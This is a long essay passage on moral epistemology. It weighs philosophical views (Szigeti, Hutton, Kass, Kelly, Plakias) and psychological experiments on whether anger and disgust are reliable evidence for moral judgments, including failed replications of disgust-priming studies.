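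Szigeti thinks Brady's position is unstable. He argues that if the woman checks for an intruder because her fear already presents the noise as a possible threat, the fear must give at least some support to the belief that there is an intruder. If it doesn't present the noise in that way, it is unclear why it should prompt her to look for reasons. This challenge is fair but may not be decisive, because people can have good reason to check for something without evidence that it has happened, as when they make sure the gas is off before going on holiday.

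On Szigeti's own theory, emotions are heuristics, fast and fallible rules of thumb. A heuristic replaces a hard question with an easier one. Someone who wants to know how common plane crashes are may instead consider how easily she can remember one, and news coverage will then lead her to overestimate how often they happen. In Szigeti's view, fear of a spider responds to whether the spider is fearsome, and we use that fear as a quick answer to whether the spider is dangerous. Since most fearsome things are dangerous, fear supports the belief that the spider is dangerous, although other evidence may overturn that belief. Guilt similarly serves as a sign that one has done wrong.

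Szigeti expects emotions to work best in familiar situations. Guilt should be a better guide when one person visibly harms another nearby than when many people each contribute to a collective harm, because they may then feel little or no guilt. He also describes an "outrage heuristic", by which people choose punishments according to how outrageous an act seems instead of how much harm it did or was meant to do. An employer cheating a worker is a familiar kind of wrong, so Ruth's anger might be a good guide to whether the owner acted wrongly but a poor one to the penalty he deserves. Szigeti mentions a similar shortcut in sexual morality, where people judge an act wrong because it revolts them, as Tom would be doing.

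The absence of an emotion can also be evidence. Szigeti says that feeling no fear gives us some reason to doubt that we are in danger. If fear is evidence of danger, then a lack of fear must be evidence against it, but this evidence may be very weak, depending on how often real dangers frighten us. Likewise, the customer's lack of anger is evidence in the owner's favour, but very weak evidence if the customer seldom gets angry about injuries to strangers.

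### Hutton's Moral Empiricism

Hutton makes a stronger claim for emotions in *Moral Experience* (2022). He thinks we can acquire ethical knowledge through emotional experience, without inferring it from principles, and he calls this view Moral Empiricism. He uses Richard Werner's example of a utilitarian who, after careful thought, has decided that slavery would be justified in the few cases where it prevented enough harm. The utilitarian then watches *Roots*, the 1977 television series about American slavery, and concludes that slavery is obviously wrong and his theory is false. He already knew what his principles implied, so he doesn't seem to have reached this conclusion by working out their consequences.

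Hutton varies the example to isolate what changed the man's mind. A viewer who understood the characters' suffering but had no capacity for emotional empathy would probably keep his original view. A reader moved by the novel might change hers, although she never saw or heard the events. The change seems to depend on emotion rather than sense perception, so Hutton concludes that moral experiences are emotions. He makes the same argument using the example of Pius, who condemns all unmarried couples who live together. Pius gets to know and admire the couple next door, learns that they are not married, and finds he can no longer condemn them.

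These examples help explain how people change their minds, but they don't show that the new judgments are better. We readily say that the utilitarian learned something because we already believe that slavery is wrong. If the two men from the park moved in next door to Tom, he might come to like them and give up his verdict, as Pius did. We would need a reason to trust his affection more than his earlier disgust before calling his new judgment moral knowledge.

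Hutton explains how an emotion could respond to moral facts without requiring any mysterious faculty. Whether an action is wrong depends on its other features, such as whether it broke a promise or hurt someone. A person whose indignation consistently responds to features that make actions wrong will therefore tend to be indignant at wrong actions.

Most people's emotions do this imperfectly. Hutton contrasts us with the sage of Confucian ethics, whose emotions always fit. If she judged every action that made her indignant to be wrong, she would always be right. Someone who grew up in a homophobic society will tend to feel indignant when gay couples show affection in public, although the couples are doing nothing wrong. Bad moods cause further errors. If people believed everything their emotions presented, they would form many false beliefs, and Hutton accepts that an unreliable habit of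 forming beliefs cannot produce knowledge. He calls this the unreliability problem.

Hutton's solution is to trust emotions selectively. A driver with poor night vision can still form reliable beliefs from what she sees if she withholds judgment after dark. Similarly, someone can watch for defeaters, which are signs that an emotion should not be trusted on a particular occasion. They include embarrassment at one's own indignation, a feeling of doubt, a mood one can't make sense of, a conflict with other beliefs, and other people's reactions. Hutton uses numerical models to show how even fallible signs can make a person's beliefs more reliable than her emotions.

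This solution only works if the signs accompany unfitting emotions more often than fitting ones. They may be absent in Tom's case, if he feels no embarrassment or doubt, his disgust agrees with his other beliefs, and his friends share it. Hutton concedes that people whose emotions are badly enough misaligned cannot acquire ethical knowledge in this way. The signs can also lead people to dismiss fitting emotions, as when someone brought up to be ashamed of anger dismisses her indignation at a real wrong. Still, an emotion too unreliable to provide knowledge may be reliable enough to count as weak evidence.

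### Do the reasons do all the work?

We can sensibly ask Ruth for her reasons for being angry, but not for her reasons for seeing a door as red. Kauppinen cites this as an important challenge to the comparison between emotion and perception. If Ruth replies that the owner kept a month's wages, that fact seems to support her verdict directly, and it's unclear what the anger adds. Brady makes a similar point about a bull with sharp horns advancing rapidly. The horns and the speed are reasons both to fear the bull and to judge it dangerous, so anyone who treated the fear as a further reason to judge it dangerous would be counting them twice.

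Szigeti replies that the fear and the judgment respond to different properties, the bull's being fearsome and its being dangerous. He thinks both can support the belief that it is dangerous, just as another person's testimony can support what we have already judged. But a witness often has information we lack, whereas the fear and the judgment depend on the same look at the bull. The fear therefore adds no new evidence, though it can still help catch a mistake in the judgment if it doesn't simply follow from it. Ruth's anger could check her verdict in the same way, but not if she became angry only because she had already decided that the owner was guilty.

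Robert Cowan offers another reply, which Hutton finds plausible. An emotion supports a belief only if the information behind it is accurate, but that information might not support the belief without the emotion. The customer also knows that the owner withheld the wages. He can't tell from this fact alone whether the owner acted wrongly, and someone who thinks an employer may do anything the contract permits could accept the fact but deny that the owner did wrong. Ruth needs some way to get from the fact to the verdict. If she has a sound principle about paying people for their work, her anger may be redundant. If the contract principle is the only one she has, her anger may first make the unpaid work seem like a reason to condemn the owner.

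### Judge and party

People judge emotions morally, as when they call an outburst unfair, and they also base moral judgments on emotions. Ronald de Sousa asks how emotions can be both judge and party in the same court. If Ruth consults only her outrage to decide whether it is justified, she will always conclude that it is.

De Sousa treats all emotions as potentially relevant, rather than using a special set of moral emotions to judge the rest. He looks for a reflective equilibrium among them, informed by reason and tempered with some irony. Tom could compare his disgust with his affection for a gay cousin, or with his pity for people who have to hide their relationships. He would be using emotions to test an emotion, but the test could still count against his disgust, just as we can use our eyes to check our eyesight by moving closer and looking again.

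Hutton describes how this kind of checking could improve a person's ethical beliefs over time. Her early beliefs, even if she based them all on emotions, help her reject some unfitting emotions later, so her next beliefs are more accurate and make better checks. But this requires the early beliefs to conflict with unfitting emotions more often than with fitting ones. If Tom feels disgust at the men, contempt for their friends and pride in being normal, his emotions agree with one another and he may never find the mistake. His best chance may be to take seriously the reactions of people who feel differently.

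### Fear of a harmless spider

A woman may learn from an expert that the spider in her bath is harmless and still fear it. Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists against a person's own judgment. This is awkward for Nussbaum's theory, because if fear includes the judgment that the spider is dangerous, the woman believes both that it is dangerous and that it isn't. People do sometimes contradict themselves, but she doesn't seem confused about the spider. Hutton thinks recalcitrant emotions make it implausible that emotions are beliefs.

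Tappolet can compare the fear to a visual illusion, which doesn't show that eyesight is generally useless. But we may call the fear irrational, whereas nobody is irrational for seeing the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal. Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, answers that our emotional systems are plastic. People can often reshape their fears over time, so it makes sense to criticise a fear in a way that wouldn't make sense for an illusion.

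Szigeti holds that a large, hairy spider can be fearsome without being dangerous, so our fear can be accurate about its fearsomeness but misleading about the danger. He adds that fear gives us some reason to believe we are in danger even when we judge on reflection that we are safe. This seems right if we can't explain the fear, because we may be responding to something we overlooked. It seems too generous if we have always feared every spider, harmless or not, because our fear is then no evidence about whether a particular spider is dangerous.

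Sometimes the recalcitrant emotion is right. In Szigeti's example, Huckleberry Finn firmly believes that he should turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he feels that this would be wrong and refuses. Suppose Tom decides that the kiss was harmless but still feels disgusted. He might be like Huck, responding to something his new opinion leaves out, or like the woman with the spider. The fact that his disgust persists doesn't show which. He would have to find out whether he is responding to anything about the two men that matters morally, or whether any such couple would disgust him because of how he grew up.

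### Support that can be defeated

None of these philosophers would accept "I am angry, so he did wrong" as conclusive. Brady doesn't think the anger supports the verdict at all, and on Nussbaum's theory anger is itself a judgment that may be false. Tappolet, Szigeti and Hutton think emotions can support beliefs, but that this support can be defeated.

Ruth would lose that support if she learned that the owner had paid in advance, because there would then be no wrong for her anger to fit. She would also lose it if she learned that a parking fine had caused most of her fury, though he might still have done wrong. But by Hutton's standard, the mere fact that she was upset would be a useful warning sign only if being upset accompanied unfitting anger more often than fitting anger.

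## What experiments show about mood, calm and moral judgment

Psychologists have mostly tested whether a feeling unrelated to a case changes people's verdicts on it. This is easier than measuring how often upset people judge wrongly, which would require an agreed list of right answers. If Ruth condemned the owner more harshly in a room that smelled of fish, the smell would be influencing her judgment for no good reason, whether or not he did wrong.

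Most of these experiments use disgust rather than anger. Landy and Goodwin (2015, *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*) explain that filth can disgust people when nobody has done anything wrong, while anger usually comes with the thought that somebody has. An experimenter who makes people angry may therefore also make them think about wrongdoing.

Researchers usually report the results as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual ratings vary). By convention, a *d* of about .2 is small, .5 is medium and .8 is large.

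### Hypnosis, foul smells and bitter drinks

In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe* (2005), Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, "take" for half of them and "often" for the rest. The participants then read six short stories about wrongdoing, half of which contained their word. They rated how wrong each act was by marking a line, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the acts more harshly when the story contained their word.

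A second experiment added a story about Dan, a student council representative who looks for discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. According to *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?* (May 2014), participants who read the story without their word rated the wrongness of Dan's conduct at 2.7 on average, while those who read it with their word rated it at 14. Some in the latter group tried to justify their suspicion with comments like "It just seems like he's up to something".

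In *Disgust as Embodied Moral Judgment* (2008), Simone Schnall and colleagues induced disgust without hypnosis. In four experiments, they released a fart spray, seated people at a filthy desk, asked them to write about a disgusting experience, or showed them the toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting*. The smell made people's moral judgments harsher in general. The other three methods did so only among people who scored high on a questionnaire about noticing bodily states, such as a dry throat.

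In *A Bad Taste in the Mouth* (2011), Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz gave people a bitter herbal drink, sweet fruit punch or water before they judged six stories from the hypnosis study. Those who had the bitter drink judged much more harshly. The table gives the sample sizes and overall effects that Landy and Goodwin list for all these experiments.

| Experiment | Source of disgust | Participants | *d* |
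|---|---|---|---|
| Wheatley and Haidt, first | Hypnosis | 45 | .53 |
| Wheatley and Haidt, second | Hypnosis | 63 | .25 (.81 for Dan's story) |
| Schnall and colleagues, first | Foul smell | 120 | .75 |
| Schnall and colleagues, second | Filthy desk | 43 | .13 |
| Schnall and colleagues, third | Disgusting memory | 69 | .04 |
| Schnall and colleagues, fourth | Film clip | 133 | .27 |
| Eskine and colleagues | Bitter drink | 54 | 1.16 |

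These samples are small, and a small sample gives a statistically significant result only when the effect in it happens to be large. Later results were much weaker. Another team used a fart spray on 58 people and found a *d* of .10. David and Olatunji trained people to associate disgust with the word "part" and found no reliable difference between their judgments of stories with and without it. Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, tested 1,412 people in two studies and found that disgust did not directly make moral judgments harsher. They also did not find the effect among people especially sensitive to their bodies, the group in which Schnall's team had found it.

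### Fifty studies together

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 studies of incidental disgust, 19 of them unpublished. The average effect was *d* = .11, with a 95% confidence interval from .04 to .19. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 14 points, that is a difference of about 1.5 points.

Even this average may be too high, because researchers and journals tend to publish studies that find an effect. The 31 published studies averaged .17 and the unpublished ones .03. Among the published studies, the small ones also tended to report larger effects, which is often a sign that small studies with weak results are missing. Landy and Goodwin used trim-and-fill, which estimates the results of missing studies and adds them to the data. After it added ten studies, the average fell to -.01. The method can mislead, since small studies might find larger effects for other reasons, such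 as using stronger ways to disgust people. But the unpublished studies also averaged close to zero, so it would be unwise to rely on the uncorrected average.

Some of the experiments may not have isolated disgust. A person seated at a filthy desk may disapprove of the experimenter for not cleaning it, and someone watching *Trainspotting* may disapprove of the drug addict searching the toilet. This disapproval could make later judgments harsher even if disgust had no effect. Landy and Goodwin therefore treat .11 as a plausible upper limit on the effect of disgust.

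Taste and smell seemed to be an exception, with an average effect of .37, compared with .13 for disgusting sights and .04 for things people read, imagined or remembered. However, the .37 average was based on only eight effect sizes, and some of the largest came from the bitter-drink experiment.

### Repeating the bitter-drink experiment

Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the bitter-drink experiment with 1,137 people in 11 studies. The drink did disgust people. They rated it 5.84 out of 7 for disgust, while those given water rated theirs 1.36. But the average wrongness ratings were 70.65 after the bitter drink, 68.94 after water and 71.29 after fruit punch. The original study had found effect sizes of 1.09 against water and 1.22 against punch. In the replications both effects were negligible, and the difference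 from punch was in the opposite direction from the original. *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as a failure.

The one apparent exception was among participants who hadn't guessed what the study was about. Those who had the bitter drink judged more harshly than those who had water, averaging 72.42 against 67.90. Schnall and others expect an effect in this group, because people who realise that a drink is affecting their mood can discount it. But participants in this group who had punch weren't disgusted, and they averaged 72.15, almost the same as those who had the bitter drink. The comparison with water is also flawed because people were more likely to guess the hypothesis after the bitter drink than after water, so those left in each group may have differed in other ways.

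Researchers are still finding effects of smell. In *Scents of right and wrong*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 36 students judge the same six acts three times, while smelling fish, strawberry or plain water. The students condemned cruelty and other harm more severely with the fish smell than with the strawberry, but the smells made no difference to their judgments of acts such as drinking urine. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that disgust specifically affects judgments about purity. The difference in the harm judgments may also be partly due to the strawberry smell, which could have put the students in a forgiving mood. The researchers also tested 93 young children and found an effect only among those aged four to five, which could easily be chance in such small groups.

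If unpleasant experiences do make people's moral judgments harsher, disgust may not be the reason. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people put a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water while they judged various offences. The ice water produced the harshest judgments. But in their second study, the vomit led people to recommend harsher punishment for purity offences than for other offences, while the ice water had the opposite effect.

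Overall, unrelated disgust has at most a small average effect on moral judgment, and quite possibly none. The smell of the park's bins is therefore not enough to dismiss Tom's verdict on the kiss. But these experiments don't show that judgments made in real agitation are reliable. A person who has just swallowed bitters isn't upset in the way Rawls had in mind, so the experiments don't test most of the calmness condition. They only weaken one argument for it, that stray feelings often corrupt moral judgments.

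### Harsher ratings and changed verdicts

May thinks philosophers have made far too much of the disgust experiments. Several philosophers wrote that hypnotised participants condemned Dan, but their average rating of 14 out of 100 is close to "not at all morally wrong". May calculates from an earlier manuscript of the study that only about a fifth of the group rated Dan above 15, and that two people went above 65. He also points out that Wheatley and Haidt found a significant difference for only two of the six stories in their first experiment and one of the seven in their second, which the averages across stories hide.

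In *The Limits of Appealing to Disgust* (2018), May concludes that disgust can at most make an existing moral judgment slightly harsher. In the hypnosis study, it raised the average wrongness rating for a case of bribery from 78.73 to 91.28, but people thought bribery was wrong anyway. He compares disgust to tiredness, which might also make people judge a little more severely, but which nobody would expect a lawyer to use to win over a jury.

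This argument is convincing about bribery, but less so about Dan. Zero on the scale meant "not at all morally wrong", so a person who moved from 0 to 14 might have gone from seeing nothing wrong to seeing something slightly wrong. May himself says it is unclear whether such a scale has a real midpoint. Landy and Goodwin also found a somewhat larger average effect, *d* = .21, in 13 studies where people judged acts that were not moral offences. The unpublished studies among them found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance, so this is only weak evidence that disgust makes people condemn innocent acts, but it is still a reason not to treat May's conclusion as settled.

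A small average effect can also include a few complete reversals. A slight change in mood might lead Tom to condemn the kiss if he were undecided, but it would probably only make him sound more severe if he were already sure. People collecting judgments for an extrapolation would therefore learn more by asking again, in a different mood, those whose first answers were near the borderline.

### Anger left over from something else

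Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock studied leftover anger in *Sober Second Thought* (1998). They showed participants either a film clip that would make them angry or a neutral one, then asked them to judge people in unrelated cases where someone had been harmed. Anger from the clip made participants more punitive. The researchers told some participants that they would have to justify their judgments to an expert. These participants were still angry, but their anger had less influence on the punishments they chose.

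That result matters for the calmness condition because the people who expected to explain themselves judged better without first becoming calm. If Ruth were still furious about a parking fine, asking her to justify the penalty she wants for the owner might help as much as giving her a week to calm down. She might also notice if her reasons had nothing to do with the wages.

Seidel and Prinz (2013) used an irritating noise to make people angry. According to Landy and Goodwin, the noise made people judge harm and unfairness more harshly, but not offences against purity. The sound of someone vomiting made them judge purity offences more harshly, but not harm or unfairness. This might mean that each feeling affects the kind of judgment it normally accompanies. But across all the studies Landy and Goodwin collected, disgust had about the same effect on judgments of purity offences (.10) as on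 judgments of other offences (.11). The noise may also have annoyed people with the experimenter, which would have given them something real to disapprove of.

Alfeo, Curci and Lanciano (2025), in *How the incidental emotions of anger and guilt influence our judgments*, distinguished momentary anger from an angry temperament. People with angrier temperaments judged other people's responsibility differently. Momentary anger was instead associated with attributing events less to internal causes and thinking less about how things could have gone better. These correlations don't show that temperament caused the judgments, but if it did, waiting for people to calm down would not remove its influence.

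The evidence that carried-over anger affects moral judgment seems better than the evidence for disgust, and anger is the kind of agitation Rawls mentions. However, the bitter-drink result also looked impressive until people repeated the experiment with a larger sample. The anger experiments also tested judgments about punishment and degrees of blame more than judgments about whether anyone did wrong.

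### Emotions about the act itself

Tom's disgust and Ruth's anger are integral emotions, so the experiments with smells and noises don't test them directly. Integral emotions are hard to study because an experimenter usually can't make an act more disgusting without changing the act. If people judge the new version more harshly, they may be responding to the change and not to their disgust.

*Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (2025) reports an attempt to avoid this problem. Roughly 200 people read about someone who went to a crowded festival while ill, in versions that varied how harmful and how disgusting the act itself seemed. Describing it as harmful accounted for 34% of the variation in how much people treated it as a moral issue, compared with 0.2% for describing it as disgusting, although a pilot study had confirmed that people found the latter version more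 disgusting. The study tested only one health behaviour, so its results may not apply to how people judge sexual behaviour.

Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman (2011) tested something closer to Tom's case. In their dilemmas, someone could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. People's answers depended more on which choice they thought would cause less harm than on whether they felt more disgust than sympathy. Disgust may still have affected what they counted as harm, but it didn't determine their answers by itself.

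Anger seems to be more closely related to moral judgment than disgust is. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, 400 people each read one of 40 short scenarios, rated how moral the act was, and said how happy, disgusted, angry, sad and scared it made them. Judgments of immorality were strongly related to anger, but not to disgust. The study can't show whether people condemned the act because they were angry or became angry because they thought it was wrong.

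May (2018) suspects that disgust usually comes after the moral judgment. He cites two studies that timed electrical activity in the brain, as well as everyday changes of attitude. For example, people who give up meat for moral reasons are more disgusted by it than people who do so for their health, and research suggests that this isn't because they were more easily disgusted to begin with. Tom may likewise have learned to disapprove of gay couples before he became disgusted by them. If so, his disgust would be a poor reason for his disapproval, and removing the disgust might not remove the disapproval.

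*Age and moral disgust* (2025) reports that people who are more easily disgusted also tend to make harsher moral judgments. This doesn't show how temporary disgust affects a person's judgments. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* criticises researchers who treat being easily disgusted and being temporarily disgusted as interchangeable. Landy and Goodwin suggest that the influence could even run the other way, because people who judge others severely may pay more attention to dog mess and body odour, and so spend more time disgusted.

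When an integral emotion accompanies a verdict, it may have caused the verdict, followed from it, or had the same cause. So the fact that they occur together doesn't by itself make the emotion the likely cause. None of these studies shows whether people would judge the same act more accurately after calming down.

### Calming down by reinterpreting the case

Some experiments do change how strongly people react to the case they are judging. They use reappraisal, which means thinking about an emotional situation in a way that makes the feeling less intense. A medical student might reappraise an operation by focusing on the anatomy instead of the blood.

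Feinberg and colleagues (2012), in *Liberating Reason From the Passions*, used reappraisal in three studies of moral dilemmas involving disgusting behaviour. People more inclined to reappraise made fewer judgments based on intuition. The wider result, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Do We Make Moral Judgments?*, was that people who reappraised the stories logically were less likely to rely on intuition.

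In another experiment, reported in *Emotion Regulation as the Foundation of Political Attitudes* (2013), people who reappraised unpleasant material reported less disgust than a control group. So the change in Feinberg's studies may well have come from weaker feelings. It may also have come from the new way of thinking, since reappraisal changes both at once.

This is better evidence about calmness than the experiments with smells and drinks, because the emotion came from the case itself. It suggests that Tom might judge the kiss differently if he thought about it with more detachment. But the researchers classified judgments as intuitive or deliberative, not as right or wrong. Someone who already thinks the kiss is harmless would see Tom's change of mind as an improvement, while Tom might say he had reasoned himself into overlooking something.

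Ruth could reappraise the withheld wages too, by telling herself that restaurants operate on thin margins or that the owner probably has worries of his own. Her anger would fade, but partly because she had stopped thinking about the dishwasher. Li, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Habitual Cognitive Reappraisal Was Negatively Related to Perceived Immorality*, give some reason to worry about this. Among 206 students, those who habitually reappraised their emotions rated offences involving harm, unfairness and disloyalty less severely. The study doesn't show that reappraisal caused this, or whose ratings were better. But if calming down does make people more lenient about harm, a calmness condition would weaken many judgments like Ruth's along with any exaggerated ones.

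People also differ in how much they already reappraise. *Gut Check* reports that those who were more inclined to reappraise disgust tended to be less conservative, even after controlling for how easily they felt disgusted. If an extrapolation required everyone to reappraise first, some people would therefore be doing what they usually do, while others would have to change how they think about moral questions. Anyone defending that requirement would need to explain why reappraising is better without assuming that the conclusions it leads to are better.

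### What calm people fail to foresee

Calm people also make predictable mistakes about what they would want or do in another state. George Loewenstein calls this the hot-cold empathy gap. In *The Heat of the Moment* (2006), he and Dan Ariely asked male students to predict their sexual choices, both when calm and when sexually aroused. When aroused, the students were more willing to have unprotected sex and to do morally questionable things to obtain sex than they had predicted when calm.

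The sample was small and entirely male, and the questions were hypothetical. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who works out a person's values by interviewing him when he is calm, because he may sincerely leave out desires that would affect what he does. The result doesn't show that those desires should count. If a student would deceive someone for sex when aroused and is ashamed of this afterwards, we have good reason to prefer his calm view. That view is plausibly a better guide to what he ought to do, even though it is a poor guide to what he will want.

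A different experiment suggests that calm people can also misjudge the moral question. In *What Constitutes Torture?* (2011), Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein asked people to evaluate interrogation methods that use isolation, exhaustion or cold. People experiencing a mild version of the same suffering were more likely to call the method torture or unethical. The researchers' explanation is that people who weren't suffering underestimated how bad it would be. The ice-water experiment by Olatunji and colleagues suggests another possibility, that discomfort makes people harsher about offences in general. But underestimation is a plausible explanation for methods whose wrongness depends largely on how much they hurt.

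The restaurant customer who remains untroubled by the withheld wages may be making a similar mistake. If comfortable people underestimate such hardship, trying to imagine it may not correct the error. He would probably do better to ask the dishwasher what the month was like and take the answer seriously, even if the dishwasher is still angry.

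## Whether disgust tracks wrongdoing

Experiments with smells and bitter drinks provide little evidence about disgust at an act itself. To decide how much Tom's reaction to the kiss should count, we need to know what disgust responds to, and whether that includes wrongdoing.

### Contamination and false alarms

Someone who dislikes olives can pick them off a pizza and eat the rest, but if she finds a cockroach on it, she will probably throw the whole pizza away. She finds olives merely distasteful, but the cockroach disgusts her, so she treats everything it touched as spoiled. In *Disgust as Heuristic*, Fischer quotes the psychologists Paul Rozin and April Fallon, who define core disgust as revulsion at the prospect of putting an offensive object in one's mouth. Such an object is a contaminant, meaning that even brief contact with it tends to make good food unacceptable. In *Body, Psyche,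 and Culture*, Haidt, Rozin and colleagues (1997) list seven kinds of things that disgusted Americans: food, animals, body products, sexual deviance, poor hygiene, contact with death, and violations of the body's outer envelope, such as wounds.

The usual explanation is that disgust evolved to protect our ancestors from poisons, parasites and infections. They couldn't see germs, but disgust led them to avoid things that often carry germs, and anything those things had touched. Gagging and vomiting got rid of what they had already swallowed. The open-mouthed face of disgust also warned other people, and seeing it can make an onlooker feel disgusted too.

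Disgust also gives many false alarms. In *The response model of moral disgust* (2018), the philosopher Alexandra Plakias mentions an experiment in which people were reluctant to drink juice that had touched a dead cockroach, even a sterilised one. This caution makes sense when mistakes in one direction are much worse than mistakes in the other. Suppose throwing away a safe meal does a hungry person 1 unit of harm and eating an infected one does her 500. If *p* is the chance of infection, eating has an expected harm of 500*p*, while throwing the meal away has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. She should throw it away whenever *p* is above 1/501, or about 0.2%. So she should reject every meal with a 1% chance of infection, although 99 out of 100 of those meals are safe.

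Her disgust might still be informative. If one meal in a thousand is infected, the meals that disgust her are ten times as likely to be infected as the average meal. But that is still only one in a hundred, so she can't conclude that any particular one is infected. If disgust at actions is just as easy to set off, it might justify a second look at an action, but not condemning it. Condemning innocent people also does much more harm than wasting dinner.

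What disgusts people depends partly on what they learn. Fischer notes that people learn to enjoy foods such as natto, a stringy fermented soybean dish from Japan, and casu marzu, a Sardinian cheese full of maggots. Parents who know about germs teach their children to be disgusted by sweets that have fallen on the floor. Groups also attach disgust to their own rules. Vegetarians may be disgusted by meat, and partisans by their opponents' politics. According to Nautilus, a science magazine, the disgust researcher Valerie Curtis thinks manners began as ways of dealing with other people without catching their diseases, and that we came to be disgusted by social "parasites" as well as real ones.

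### Repugnance as evidence

After scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep called Dolly from an adult cell, the American bioethicist Leon Kass published an essay calling for a ban on human cloning. In the longer version, *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998), he concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them, though he adds that this is not always an improvement. But he thinks in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom we can't fully put into words.

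Kass thinks nobody can give a fully adequate argument for our horror at father-daughter incest, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, rape or murder, and that this doesn't make the horror suspect. In his view, we would instead be suspicious of someone who tried to explain the horror of incest by the genetic risks of inbreeding alone. He puts cloning in the same category. He considers widespread revulsion prima facie evidence of a violation, so the burden of proof is on people who want to dismiss it as timidity or superstition.

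Kass is right that people can know something without being able to explain it. May (2016) rejects Kass's conclusion in *Repugnance as Performance Error* but accepts this point, noting that English speakers can recognise a grammatical sentence without knowing the rules. However, most of Kass's examples don't show that repugnance detects wrongs we would otherwise miss. We can explain what is wrong with murder, even if no argument seems to match its horror, and someone who never felt disgust could understand the explanation. A father who has sex with his daughter abuses her dependence on him, and someone who mutilates a corpse shows contempt for the dead person and hurts the family.

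To support his conclusion, Kass needs cases where repugnance is correct and there are no other sufficient reasons. But these are the cases where his opponents will deny that it is correct. He also gives no way to recognise a "crucial case" without already knowing which repugnances are wise, so Tom could say that the kiss is a crucial case.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan makes a similar claim from a different political direction. He defends liberals who call racism or homophobia disgusting, and thinks we sometimes need disgust to see accurately what is at stake in the law. In one of his examples, which Plakias describes, a man who had committed a sadistic murder asked a court to return some of his property, including pornography and a photograph of the victim. The court refused, saying that returning it would offend basic concepts of decency. Kahan thinks almost everyone will agree with the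 decision, and that the only viable basis for it is that the request was disgusting.

It seems a judge could refuse the murderer's request for the photograph without feeling any disgust. The murderer might enjoy it as a souvenir of what he did to his victim, which would further insult her and be painful for her family. Disgust may well have helped people notice the insult, which would be enough to make it useful but not indispensable. Plakias adds that people already knew the murder was wrong, so their disgust may only have affected what they thought the murderer should be allowed to have.

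### Kelly's suspicion

The philosopher Daniel Kelly argues in *Yuck!* (2011) that we should be suspicious of disgust and give it no weight in deciding whether something is morally acceptable. He thinks disgust evolved to protect people from poison and infection, and that groups later co-opted it to enforce their norms. People then feel disgust at the thought of breaking a norm, and they avoid those who break one as if they were dirty. These reactions help keep people obedient, but they work just as well for a pointless or cruel norm as for a good one.

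His strongest evidence is disgust's history of false positives, including its use against whole groups of people, which Nussbaum calls projective disgust. Defenders of disgust reply that the same argument would count against anger, guilt and pride, which have also led people to do terrible things. They also say that an emotion that sometimes misleads us may still usually be right. Fischer adds that people also disagree about what is wrong, so disagreement about what is disgusting is not a special problem for disgust.

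These replies allow for a defence of disgust but don't provide one. On Kelly's account of the origins of disgust, people may since have learned to be disgusted mainly by real wrongs, but we can't presume that they have, because a group could teach its members to be disgusted by almost anything. Someone who wants to rely on disgust therefore has to say which wrongs it responds to and why.

### A way to discourage imitation

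Plakias suggested in 2013 that moral disgust tracks social contagion, the tendency of bad behaviour to spread when people imitate it. Fischer objects that plenty of bad behaviour spreads without disgusting anyone, such as failing to declare tips to the tax office or taking office supplies home. Many of the acts that disgust us most, like bestiality, don't spread. One could reply that they would spread if they weren't disgusting, but Fischer points out that we have little evidence for this, since anger or fear of harm might stop them just as well. Contagion also doesn't explain why the worst acts are wrong, since we would condemn a vicious rape and murder just as strongly if nobody were likely to copy it.

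In her later paper, Plakias no longer uses disgust as evidence for moral judgments. On her response model, a person first judges that someone has broken a norm and then reacts with disgust. This reaction makes the person less likely to imitate the norm-breaker, punishes the norm-breaker with rejection, and signals to others that they shouldn't imitate him. Imitation is a quick way to learn how to behave, but people who imitate indiscriminately will also copy cheats. For example, if enough people push into a queue, those already in it will stop waiting their turn.

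She thinks disgust fits a violation when the disgusted person endorses the norm and the violation is contagious. Whether a violation is contagious depends on the circumstances. In a town that punishes people who fail to recycle, one household's failure is unlikely to spread, so disgust would be unfitting. If there were no penalty, disgust could be fitting. By this standard, disgust at homosexuality is never fitting, even for people who think it is wrong, because sexual orientation does not spread from person to person.

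This gives Tom a reason to distrust his reaction, but Plakias's conditions can also be met when nobody has done wrong. Imagine a village whose people believe that widows should never remarry. One remarries and seems happier, and two others follow her example. The villagers endorse the norm, the widows face no legal punishment, and the behaviour is spreading, so disgust would be fitting by her account. Plakias accepts that the account covers social norms and hygiene rules as well as moral norms, and she isn't trying to show that disgust identifies wrongs. So someone extrapolating the villagers' values could not conclude that the widows had done anything wrong from the fact that disgust at them was fitting in her sense.

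### Cheating and lost trust

Victor Kumar argues in *Foul Behavior* that people often feel disgust at "reciprocity violations" (cheating, dishonesty and exploitation), and that disgust fits these wrongs because they can pollute and circulate. A 2021 podcast episode about the paper, Journal Entries' *Foul Behavior with Victor Kumar*, explains that such acts pollute social relationships by eroding shared expectations of trust. A colleague who cheats on his expenses makes everyone else wonder whether they are fools to be honest. Disgust leads people to avoid him and helps them agree on sanctions.

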